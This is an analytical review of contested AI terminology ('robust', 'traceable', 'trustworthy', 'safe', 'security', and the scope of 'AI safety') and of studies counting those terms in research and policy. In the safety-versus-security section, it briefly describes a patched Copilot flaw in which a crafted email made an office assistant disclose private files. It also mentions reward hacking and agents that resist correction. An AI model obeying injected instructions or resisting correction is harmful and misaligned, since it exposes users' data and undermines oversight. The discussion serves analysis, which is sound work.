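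Spelling out the details can also help resolve a research dispute. Tibo and colleagues describe two papers that seemed to disagree about whether making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate. One reported that it does. The other reported a conflict only for attacks that produce images unlike real data, not for those that produce realistic images. Tibo and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to what each group wanted "robustness" to capture. This is close to a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense, although researchers must still decide which attacks are worth defending against.

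### Traceable

A system is called traceable when someone can work back from one thing to another, but people who use the word often have different starting points and endpoints in mind.

For the fracture classifier, a data specialist would want to trace each training image back to the hospital and scanner that produced it and the doctor who labelled it. If one doctor had mislabelled hundreds of images, the company could find and remove those images.

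An auditor would more likely start from a decision and look for the input, model version and steps that led to it. This takes more work for AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage, from the information an agent reads to the actions it takes, and counts the completeness of these logs among its measures of trustworthiness. But a complete record of a medical agent's work would contain patients' private details, and the paper calls for redaction where privacy requires it.

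Someone whose fracture went undetected would want to trace the mistake to a person who must answer for it. Good data records and logs don't guarantee this. Suppose the supplier has documented the origin of every training image. A reseller installs the classifier, the hospital's IT department sets the threshold for reporting a fracture, and a ward manager lets the software close cases without a radiologist. After a missed fracture, investigators can trace all the data the classifier learned from. But they can't trace responsibility to anyone, because no contract or policy specifies who has the authority to approve unsupervised use, and each party blames another.

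Logs might show which account changed the threshold, but not whether the account's owner had a duty to check the consequences. Conversely, a director can accept full responsibility for a system whose training data nobody can identify. Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for cases where AI helps to cause harm but no one can fairly be blamed, because the system acts with some independence and nobody could have predicted what it did. The hospital's gap has a simpler cause, and the hospital could have closed it by making someone responsible.

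Machine learning also makes it harder for engineers to trace a program back to its written requirements. Delseny and colleagues explain that nobody can write down everything that makes a shape in a camera image a pedestrian, which is a major reason for training a model on examples. Part of the model's behaviour therefore comes from the data and doesn't correspond to any written requirement.

### Responsible and trustworthy

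Some philosophers want policymakers to stop using the labels "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". On most philosophical accounts, only a moral agent can bear responsibility, and only something with suitable motives, such as goodwill towards those who rely on it, can deserve trust. Current AI systems meet neither condition, so these critics argue that calling a system responsible or irresponsible is a category mistake.

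They also think the labels could do harm. A patient who believes the software let her down may not think to blame the company that sold it. Companies may discover that making a product seem more human raises trust faster than making it work better. Users may suffer needless distress if they feel betrayed by a machine that has only malfunctioned. The critics propose describing systems as "reliable", "safe", "explainable" or "interpretable", and "sustainable", and keeping the moral words for people, who can be responsible or trustworthy about AI. Since most policies already call for these qualities, they expect the change to cause little disruption.

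Defenders of the two labels can reply that they were always about people and processes. "Responsible AI" is typically a heading for rules on research and use, the duties of developers, and concerns about inclusion. China's 2019 principles and India's 2021 principles both use the phrase, and neither set treats the software itself as responsible. The critics accept this but point out that most of the public will only ever see the label. They admit that the danger of misunderstanding is speculative, because they knew of no experiments on how people understand the two phrases.

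The reply that these labels describe people can be tested by rewriting the phrases with people as the subject. "Responsible AI" can usually be rewritten this way without losing anything, as in "the hospital buys, tests and uses AI responsibly". "Trustworthy AI" is harder to rewrite. The EU expert group's guidelines hold that AI systems themselves can be trustworthy. The title of a 2023 US executive order applied "trustworthy" to the development and use of AI, which the critics welcomed, but its text referred four times to trustworthy AI systems. The reply therefore works well for "responsible AI" but only partly for "trustworthy AI".

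One weakness in the critics' argument is that their claim of a category mistake depends on a particular theory of trust. A minority of philosophers allow trust in objects, and dependability engineers define trust as accepted dependence. By the engineers' definition, a brake can be trustworthy. The critics answer that these accounts make reliability a condition of trustworthiness anyway, so it would be clearer to say "reliable". But they treat "reliable" as interchangeable with "robust", and that word conveys little by itself, as the invented classifier shows. They partly recognise this problem, noting that ChatGPT may be reliable at producing natural-sounding text but much less reliable at producing the particular words a developer expects.

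The new words also don't cover everything the old ones did. The fracture classifier could be reliable, safe and explainable even if its supplier trained it on records that a hospital had no right to share. In that case it would fail the European definition of "trustworthy", which includes lawfulness. The critics would ask whether the supplier behaved responsibly, which is sensible, but a policy would then need one vocabulary for the software and another for the people. Their strongest argument is against calling a machine "responsible", because that can obscure who answers for a mistake. How much harm results from using "trustworthy" depends on whether ordinary readers misunderstand it, which conceptual analysis can't determine.

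### Safe

The same critics use a gun to illustrate "safe", and say a safe gun does not misfire or cause harm beyond its intended function. Many safety engineers would reject this definition. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety must also cover harm from a system doing exactly what its makers intended. The security company Trail of Bits published the report in March 2023, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026.

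Khlaaf mainly objects that AI researchers confuse safety with meeting system requirements. In engineering, a system requirement describes what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. Khlaaf counts value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, as a system requirement because it also starts from what people want. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may do while satisfying them. For a self-driving car, the system requirement might be to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane, but sometimes made cyclists brake that hard by cutting in front of them, would meet the system requirement and violate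 the safety requirement.

The US software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs is a real example of this. Testing it against its specification would not have found the problem, which was in the specification itself.

Alignment researchers could fairly object that they don't equate human values with a written specification. Their work on reward hacking, for instance, begins with systems that satisfy a stated objective in ways nobody wanted. Khlaaf's criticism is more convincing against developers who make a system follow the wishes of its users or owners and then call it safe, since those wishes may harm other people. Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety, because even systems built with good intentions cause unforeseen harm and need a risk assessment. That is a good reason to consider alignment insufficient, but a weaker reason to exclude it, since a risk assessment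 should check whether a system pursues the wrong goal.

Under this distinction, a safety team identifies hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and estimates how likely and how severe each one is, rather than checking a list of desired behaviours. For example, Khlaaf considers a language model whose biased text disadvantages some groups, and rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. Such estimates require a description of where and how people will use the system, which the car industry calls an operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack one, and that nobody can properly evaluate their safety without it. "Safe" therefore needs a stated domain for much the same reason as "robust".

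### Safety and security

Everyday English barely distinguishes safety from security, and some languages use one word for both. In AI, the distinction now affects institutions as well as research. The British government, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the two by intent. By their definitions, a safe AI system avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, data or conditions of use, while a secure one withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

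They explain why intent matters with an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can tell if interference has garbled it. But an intruder can change the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender and recipient need a secret key to detect deliberate changes. The invented fracture classifier is similarly weak against an opponent, with 31% accuracy compared with 93% against random noise. Someone who tested it only on random noise would badly overestimate how well it withstands attack.

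Khlaaf had already distinguished safety from security differently, by the direction of the harm. Safety stops a system from harming its surroundings, and security protects the system from harm by its surroundings. The two proposals agree on simple cases but disagree on others, including some that neither definition by Lin and colleagues covers.

| Case | Division by intent | Division by direction of harm |
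|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an X-ray image causes a wrong diagnosis | Safety | Safety |
| A malicious email makes an office assistant disclose private files | Security | Security, and safety if the disclosure harms someone |
| Someone asks a chatbot for disinformation, and it complies without any trick or intrusion | Neither definition, as worded | Safety |
| An employee publishes a model's parameters by mistake | Neither definition, as worded | Probably security |

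The office assistant example is based on a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, described by Qi and colleagues, that has since been patched. A specially written email could have exposed sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

The chatbot case is the most difficult for Lin and colleagues. The harm is intentional, so it falls outside their definition of safety. It also falls outside their definition of security, because the user only asked the model to do something and did not attack it or its data. Elsewhere in the paper they assign deliberate misuse for disinformation to security, but list content filters, a common defence against it, as safety tools. They could fix this by extending security to cover malicious use as well as attacks. The employee's mistake would still fit neither definition, because the harm is unintended but the AI system did not cause it.

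Dividing safety from security by direction handles the chatbot more easily, but it often puts one incident in both categories. If an intruder corrupts the fracture classifier's training data, the corruption is a security failure and the missed fractures are a safety failure. Lin and colleagues similarly accept that security breaches can cause safety failures. This overlap does little harm as long as someone deals with both failures. A gap between the categories is more dangerous because it could leave nobody responsible for misuse.

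Dividing safety from security by intent splits robustness between them. Lin and colleagues place robustness to distribution shift under safety and robustness to attack under security. In a hospital that followed them, one team would handle the classifier's 78% result at the new site and another would handle its 31% result under attack, so neither team alone could assess the supplier's claim that the classifier is "robust".

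## The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

"AI safety" names a research field as well as a property of systems, and researchers disagree about which work belongs to the field. Suppose a foundation offers grants for "AI safety research". One applicant wants to test whether the fracture classifier misses more fractures in Black patients than in white ones. Another wants to study whether very capable AI systems would try to gain power over people. The foundation has to decide whether both proposals are eligible before it can compare them.

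Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that both should be. They compare three definitions of the field, which they call conceptions:

- Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
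- Under the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

The table applies the three conceptions to some typical projects.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a classifier misses more fractures in one ethnic group | Yes | No | Yes, if the team uses safety-engineering methods |
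| A philosophical argument that capable AI agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| A proposal to license very large training runs | Yes | Yes, if meant to prevent catastrophe | No |
| Detecting inputs unlike a model's training data | Yes, if meant to prevent harm | Only if it should help with future catastrophes | Yes |
| Explaining a refused loan so that the applicant can challenge it | Not necessarily | No | No |

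Even the Safety Conception leaves out some ethical work. For example, a rejected applicant may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out much of the research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on ways AI could improve life.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers use a narrower concept of AI safety than they believe they do. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, and an operative concept, which actually determines their decisions. For example, if a foundation announced that it funds any research that reduces harm from AI but rejected every proposal about bias, its manifest concept of AI safety would be broad and its operative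 concept narrow.

As evidence of the broad concept, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the stated mission of the US AI Safety Institute, and Wikipedia, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI. As evidence of the narrow one, they point out that the same Wikipedia article goes on to describe the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A research agenda from 2021 by Hendrycks and colleagues puts the emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival or control. Bowman's 2022 guide to the field uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, although it admits that "AI safety" is vague enough to allow other readings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly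 means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

These texts show that people define AI safety differently, but they are weaker evidence of a gap between what people say and what they do, because nearly all of them are definitions or mission statements. Decisions about particular cases, such as which papers a safety workshop rejected as off-topic, would be better evidence. The closest evidence Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer is a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which concluded that members of the AI safety community are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

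Harding and Kirk-Giannini have even less evidence that anyone holds the Engineering Conception. Their main example is Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who proposed an approach "inspired by" system safety engineering. But they wanted it to bring together people working on ethical risks and people working on extreme risks, and they did not say that other methods fall outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some of the researchers they cite only want AI developers to learn from safety engineering.

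### Choosing a concept by its purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then turn from what "AI safety" means to what it should mean. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which is judging a concept by how well it serves certain purposes and revising it if another would serve them better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and help reduce the harm AI causes.

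They argue that the Safety Conception unites a varied field. A philosopher asking whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power has little in common with an engineer building a detector for unusual inputs, but both want to prevent harm from AI. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception would exclude a lot of central work, because most technical research uses existing models and its methods apply to minor harms as readily as to catastrophic ones. It would also separate problems that have a common cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosopher. Any definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and it is hard to see what would unite them with the rest.

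This argument depends on which research is central, which is itself disputed. Someone who sees controlling superhuman AI as the field's core could say that the Catastrophic Conception does unite the field, and that detectors for unusual inputs belong in it only when they serve that goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, of two papers reporting similar experiments, only one might then count as safety research, because only that one mentioned future systems. But their own definition also sorts projects by aim. If one team makes an image classifier more stable under blur to prevent missed diagnoses, and another does the same to sell more cameras, only the first team is doing AI safety under their definition.

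Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to argue that the Safety Conception would also reduce harm. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and policymakers choose which experts to consult by how much those experts know about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts in these decisions. In the "Engineering Scenario", all harms count, but the projects must use engineering methods and the experts must be engineers. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably reduce harm most, because the other two communities would exclude some useful projects and people from the start.

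That conclusion nearly follows from the descriptions, since only the Safe Scenario has a community that ranks projects purely on merit. Choosing from a longer list of projects can't produce a worse result than choosing from a shorter one if funders know which projects are best, but real funders don't. It would be fairer to give all three communities the same imperfect judgement and then see which definition leads to better choices.

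The answer isn't obvious. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. If so, a broad community might prefer the fracture study because it would show results within a year, even if the study of power-seeking would prevent more harm. A separate budget for catastrophic risk would guard against this bias, but it would probably also pay for some weak projects.

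They do have arguments that don't rely on the imagined communities. Some catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones. For example, AI could undermine democratic processes so badly that people permanently lose political power. Experts on social harms may therefore have useful ideas about both the familiar and the catastrophic risks. Under the Catastrophic Conception, researchers who study present systems also have to argue that their results will carry over to future ones, and those who already accept the conception are the most willing to do so. Developers could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish how large the effects are.

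Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition of AI safety affects which projects funders prioritise and which experts policymakers listen to, though they don't claim that it harms anyone directly. They cite sociological work on how the boundaries of disciplines shape research, but they don't measure this effect or give a case in which a funder or government changed its priorities because of how it defined AI safety. Funders' priorities could also shape the definition. Roytburg and Miller describe the field as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. Donors with that priority would probably fund much the same research under another name.

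Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by merit would still prioritise this work if it reduced harm better than the alternatives, though they suspect it does not. Someone who considers human extinction likely this century could accept their definition, the Safety Conception, and rank the projects in the opposite order, so adopting it would not settle which projects to fund.

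Their practical advice is less controversial than their definition. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to stop expecting applicants to mention catastrophic risk. The two communities rarely write papers together, so this would be a real change, but institutions could do all of it without defining AI safety.

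### The case for a separate name

Some researchers who work on extinction risk agree that "AI safety" is a broad term, so they want a different name for their own work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call it "existential safety". They focus on extinction because it is more concrete than global catastrophe in general and because people broadly agree that human survival is important. They explicitly decline to argue that survival should override other ethical priorities.

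Critch and Krueger see existential safety as connected to today's problems. A technique that stops self-driving cars from killing people might also work on much more powerful systems. If it doesn't, its earlier success could create "a false sense of security". Fairness and accountability could also become matters of existential safety once AI has a much larger effect on the world, since badly governed institutions can already endanger the public. They observe that people often don't count fairness as a safety problem, because many unfair systems pose no immediate and direct risk to anyone's body or property.

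In a post from November 2020, Critch defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, and existential safety as "an extreme special case with unique challenges". By this definition, AI safety covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligence. Critch accepts that the term "AI safety" may help to build coalitions, but warns against declaring that it always means, or should always mean, existential safety. He says the various terms, like knives and forks, are all important but not interchangeable.

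Critch also scored ten research areas by how much they could help with existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 and fairness 6, but gave robustness to distribution shift and learning people's preferences only 1 each. He thought fairness research helps because it shows governments that they can reasonably demand more of AI companies. A narrow goal therefore doesn't have to exclude the topics that AI ethics researchers study, which is what Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear would happen. Still, fairness researchers might not welcome support from people who value their work mainly as a way to prevent extinction.

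Another argument for a separate name is that different goals call for different standards of success. Soares (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, calls an AGI "safe" if the risk that its deployment kills over a billion people is 50% or lower. Soares sets this low bar deliberately, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that with current techniques people are not on course even to avoid near-certain extinction. A hospital regulator could not use "safe" in this way, and a reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would badly misunderstand the post.

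However, a new name may not keep its narrow meaning. Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, "alignment" originally referred to the hard technical problem of building an AI system so well matched to people's values that they could safely delegate to it. After GPT-3, an early large language model, researchers began to use the term for getting language models to do what users want. Krueger thinks the newer usage makes the situation look better than it is, because a company can truthfully report progress on "alignment" without making progress on the original problem.

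Critch predicted that technical terms would last if they matched everyday usage. "Alignment" seems to have moved towards its everyday meaning, and "AI safety" may well do the same. "Existential safety" has a better chance of staying narrow because the restriction is part of the phrase.

### Has "safety" become too broad?

Researchers give opposite accounts of how "AI safety" came to have several meanings. In Krueger's account, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase around 2015 and broadened it to include ordinary problems, such as preventing car crashes, to make their work look legitimate. Others later popularised "existential safety" to counter this dilution of the term.

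In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has expanded beyond its meaning in traditional safety engineering, which deals with harm to human health, property and the environment. They say it now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and less severe harm, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute this expansion, which psychologists call "concept creep", mainly to the technology, since a chatbot can affect its users' moods in ways that older machines could not.

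Extinction is the original subject of AI safety in Krueger's history and a late addition in Fearnley and Habli's. Both accounts could be correct, because they follow different communities. But Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with later statements by AI researchers and governments, rather than tracking one group's usage over time. Their examples show that people in AI use "safety" more broadly than traditional engineers did, but do not quite show that the word's meaning gradually broadened. The engineering definition they start from is also open to question. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as drawing on conventional safety science, although the Blueprint's safety principle covers discrimination and bias.

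Fearnley and Habli don't take a position on whether the expansion is good overall, but they think it encourages more complete risk assessments. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" might refer to broken bones, depression or biased treatment, a supplier has to specify which of these its safety case covers.

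But they also report complaints that the term now covers too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas objected that its declaration stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli add that keeping the fields separate can make it easier to assign responsibilities and choose suitable methods, which is a good reason not to merge AI safety and AI ethics completely.

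Each side also argues that the other's definition enables "safetywashing". Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that companies will use a narrow definition to appear responsible while resisting regulation. Fearnley and Habli cite Ren and colleagues, who warn that if people conflate safety with other desirable properties, companies can present general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Since a company could do either, the risk of safetywashing is not a reason to prefer a broad or a narrow definition, but it is a reason to ask companies which harm they claim to have reduced.

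Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry more about defining the field too narrowly. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

One review of AI safety research searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers. It sorted them by the type of risk they address. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers. The smallest concerned "undesirable behavior", such as agents that resist correction, and included the papers that discuss extinction directly.

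These results are good evidence that many researchers work on ordinary safety problems, but weaker evidence about what "AI safety" means. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robustness could qualify without using the phrase "AI safety". They also required each paper to state a need for safe AI, which removed some irrelevant work. As they acknowledge, they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Existential risk could make up a much larger share of a review that included those sources.

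Some writers want a broad definition because of its effect on policy. Lazar and Nelson (2023), whom Fearnley and Habli quote, argue that making advanced AI safe also means addressing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. US Vice President Kamala Harris similarly called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a November 2023 speech. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was warier, noting that even this speech firmly tied policymaking to "safe AI". *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a newsletter piece written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, recommends "responsible AI" instead, one of the labels that some philosophers want to abolish.

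### Which disagreements are about words

Chalmers's test, in which people stop using the disputed word and check what disagreement is left, works well here. The foundation could drop "AI safety" and offer grants for "research that aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI". Applicants would then know that the fracture study was unlikely to qualify, and nobody would need to argue about whether it was safety research.

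Much of the apparent conflict between Critch and the defenders of a broad field disappears in the same way. Critch, Harding and Kirk-Giannini all think that "AI safety" should cover self-driving cars, but they disagree about how to organise research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any separate discipline for existential risk alone, "regardless of what label" it is given. Critch wants researchers to treat existential safety as a distinct technical objective. A distinct objective doesn't strictly require a separate discipline, but the foundation would probably set up its grants differently depending on which position it adopted.

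Some people reject the whole field of AI safety because they dislike the philosophy behind one part of it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, as philosophers do with justice. A critic could then reject one view of AGI's place in human history without opposing research into safer AI. The distinction would resolve some misunderstandings, although the critic might still object to how much money that view attracts.

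The terms "near-term" and "long-term" cause confusion because they combine when a harm might happen with how severe it would be. Krueger objects that "long-term safety" implied extinction was a distant risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find the division too simple because some research, such as work on adversarial attacks, is relevant to both present and future systems. The foundation could avoid the confusion by specifying the harm and the period separately. It would still have to decide how much to spend on an unlikely catastrophe compared with a smaller harm that is already happening.

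Researchers also differ over method. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, write that the names of fields such as AI safety and fair machine learning "ought not be taken too seriously", because researchers in all of them agree that AI should be both safe and fair. But safety researchers tend to treat human values as something a system can learn by observing people, while fairness researchers try to express institutions' existing standards in mathematics. Even with a shared definition of "safe", the hospital would still have to choose between these approaches.

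The hardest disagreement is over priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", in which critics say that focusing on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. They also describe a "scoping argument", in which engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system. Better definitions could help with the engineers' complaint. For example, "inclusive" might be defined to require that the fracture classifier perform equally well for specified groups. But better definitions would do little to settle the distraction argument, which depends partly on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, and Roytburg and Miller chose not to judge it.

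## Counting the terms across papers and policies

The largest count of the field's terms comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) searched 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms based on NIST's risk framework. Their title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word he keeps using doesn't mean what he thinks it means. They suspected that policymakers and AI researchers had the same problem. In *Trust Issues*, the same three researchers (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) added a comparison with ten policy documents from five countries. The papers they counted are now mainly of historical interest because they all predate ChatGPT.

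The search covered English titles and abstracts. The researchers added "trust" to NIST's list of terms and dropped "valid" and "accurate" because those two words brought in papers on subjects such as predicting house prices. A paper counted once for each term it contained, however often the term appeared. At least one term appeared in 322,209 papers (14%), and 88% of these contained only one.

In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276, although accountability is prominent in the policy documents of all five countries. The choice of search words may explain part of this ranking. The published list includes "reliable", so a paper matched if it made the routine claim that a method "produces reliable results", but the list omits "fair", "transparent" and "robust". It does include "accountable", so word forms can't explain why accountability came last.

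*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) also started from the NIST framework, but it removed "reliability", "robustness", "safety" and "security" from its search because people use these words to describe AI in general. Those are four of the five most frequent terms in the Georgetown count. A ranking of terms therefore depends heavily on which words researchers exclude as too vague.

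### What the papers meant

For each term, Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 that contained it, 650 in all. They compared how researchers used the term with NIST's definition.

| Term | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half matched NIST's sense. About a third used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
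| Safety | About half matched NIST's sense. The rest used AI to make something else safer, for example in construction or medicine |
| Security | About half applied AI to security problems, usually in computing. Eight mentioned security in passing, as in "food security" |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical part of an algorithm. The rest dealt with racial or gender bias, or ways to address bias |
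| Resilience | Two-thirds matched NIST's sense. About a third concerned the resilience of other things, including pigs |
| Accountability | Most studied the concept or its importance, and did not propose a way to achieve it |

One of the "safety" papers described an algorithm that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. An official who wanted to know whether AI was becoming safer would learn nothing from it. Counting papers that contain "bias" is even more misleading. In machine learning, a bias can be one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an "inductive bias" is an assumption that leads an algorithm to prefer some patterns over others. The count could therefore rise without any new research on discrimination.

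The 2023 brief is inconsistent about these results. Its summary describes researchers as "evenly split" between the two meanings of "bias", but its main text reports that nearly two-thirds used the technical meaning, the figure that *Trust Issues* repeats. The summary also lists "security" among the terms that most papers used in NIST's sense. But according to the main text, about half of the 50 papers applied AI to security and another eight used the word in passing, which leaves roughly 17 that could have used it in NIST's sense.

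Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the most cited papers may not be typical, and they don't report whether different readers classified the same paper in the same way. Most of the "robustness" papers matched NIST's definition, but that definition is broad enough to cover both a study of blurred images and a study of deliberate attacks. The reading is therefore good evidence that some words have unrelated meanings, but it can't show that the papers matching NIST's definitions agreed with one another.

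Probasco and colleagues also checked the calls for papers from 11 major AI conferences. "Accountability" and "fairness" each appeared in none of the calls in 2019 but in six in 2023, while "reliability" appeared in none throughout that period. Conference organisers seem to have adopted the vocabulary of policy sooner than most authors.

### The same six words in five countries

The Georgetown team compared policies from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are close US allies, and all five countries invest heavily in AI, so the results may not apply to the EU or China. The documents range from voluntary principles to binding rules. Six terms appeared in every country's guidance: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The table summarises how the countries treated three of them.

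| | Accountability | Fairness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Human oversight. Affected people can challenge decisions and may receive compensation | No unfair discrimination. Affected people help judge what is fair | Results explained to users, creators, legal representatives and the public |
| Canada | People can intervene in higher-impact systems. A senior official answers for each government system | An impartial decision-maker, a right to be heard, reasons and no undue delay | More detail for higher-impact systems, including an account of the training data |
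| Japan | Responsibility falls on those able to reduce the harm. Affected people have a role | No discrimination on listed grounds, such as race, gender and age | "Case by case" |
| United Kingdom | Records that an auditor can check. Affected people can challenge decisions | No discrimination. Affected people help judge what is fair | A discussion with a competent person, with attention to children and other vulnerable groups |
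| United States | Stressed, but with no process for assigning it inside government | No discrimination, with an emphasis on civil rights | How the system works and what it decided, for users and "others, as appropriate" |

The largest difference concerns fairness, which the Canadian account treats as a matter of procedure and the Japanese account as a matter of discrimination. A benefits office whose software rejects one ethnic group far more often than another might satisfy much of the Canadian account, but fail the Japanese one, if it hears every applicant promptly and gives clear reasons. Canada also requires decisions to be free from "a reasonable apprehension of bias", but "bias" there concerns the decision-maker's impartiality, which is neither of the meanings that Probasco and colleagues found in research papers.

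The team drew two different conclusions from this comparison. Toney-Wails and colleagues write in *Trust Issues* that the differences "do not represent substantial disagreements" about common principles and that governments could overcome them. In a late 2023 commentary, CSET, the Georgetown centre where they worked, used the same six terms and five countries but called the variation "significant enough to potentially affect interoperability and technology sharing".

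Both conclusions could be true, since countries can agree on principles while imposing different duties on suppliers. But the commentary gives no example of a product that met one country's rules and failed another's, and most of the differences are omissions rather than contradictions. For example, only the United Kingdom asks suppliers to offer users a conversation with a competent person, but a supplier could pay to offer this everywhere without violating the other countries' requirements. A country that leaves discrimination out of one AI document may also prohibit it elsewhere in its law. The evidence therefore fits the milder conclusion better, at least for these five allies.

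The comparison between policy and research is weaker than the large number of papers suggests. The team searched the papers for a list of terms based on NIST's, but built a list of 19 themes for the policy documents as they read them. The list of themes has no entry for safety, reliability or robustness, even though the team describes Australia's principles as intended to make AI "safe, secure, and reliable". Governments probably do write more about accountability and researchers more about reliability, but using two different lists exaggerates the difference.

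### Counts that include language models

*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift from broad themes such as "ethics" and "machine learning" in 2019–2022 to "large language model", "generative artificial intelligence" and "responsible AI" in 2023–2024. The Georgetown papers end too early to include this shift. Several later counts include it, but they sort papers by topic instead of searching for the same 13 terms.

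*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers on AI safety grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics, at 6.0%. A LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, found similar growth at three machine-learning conferences, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Both relied on language models, which can make systematic mistakes, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain growth this large.

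The number of "responsible AI" papers appears to have grown more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 992 at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. Over the same year, the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count more than tripled, from 160 to 580. The meaning of "responsible AI" is also changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds human agency, environmental sustainability and human oversight to its framework. If future counts include papers on these subjects, the total will rise even if researchers' work stays the same.

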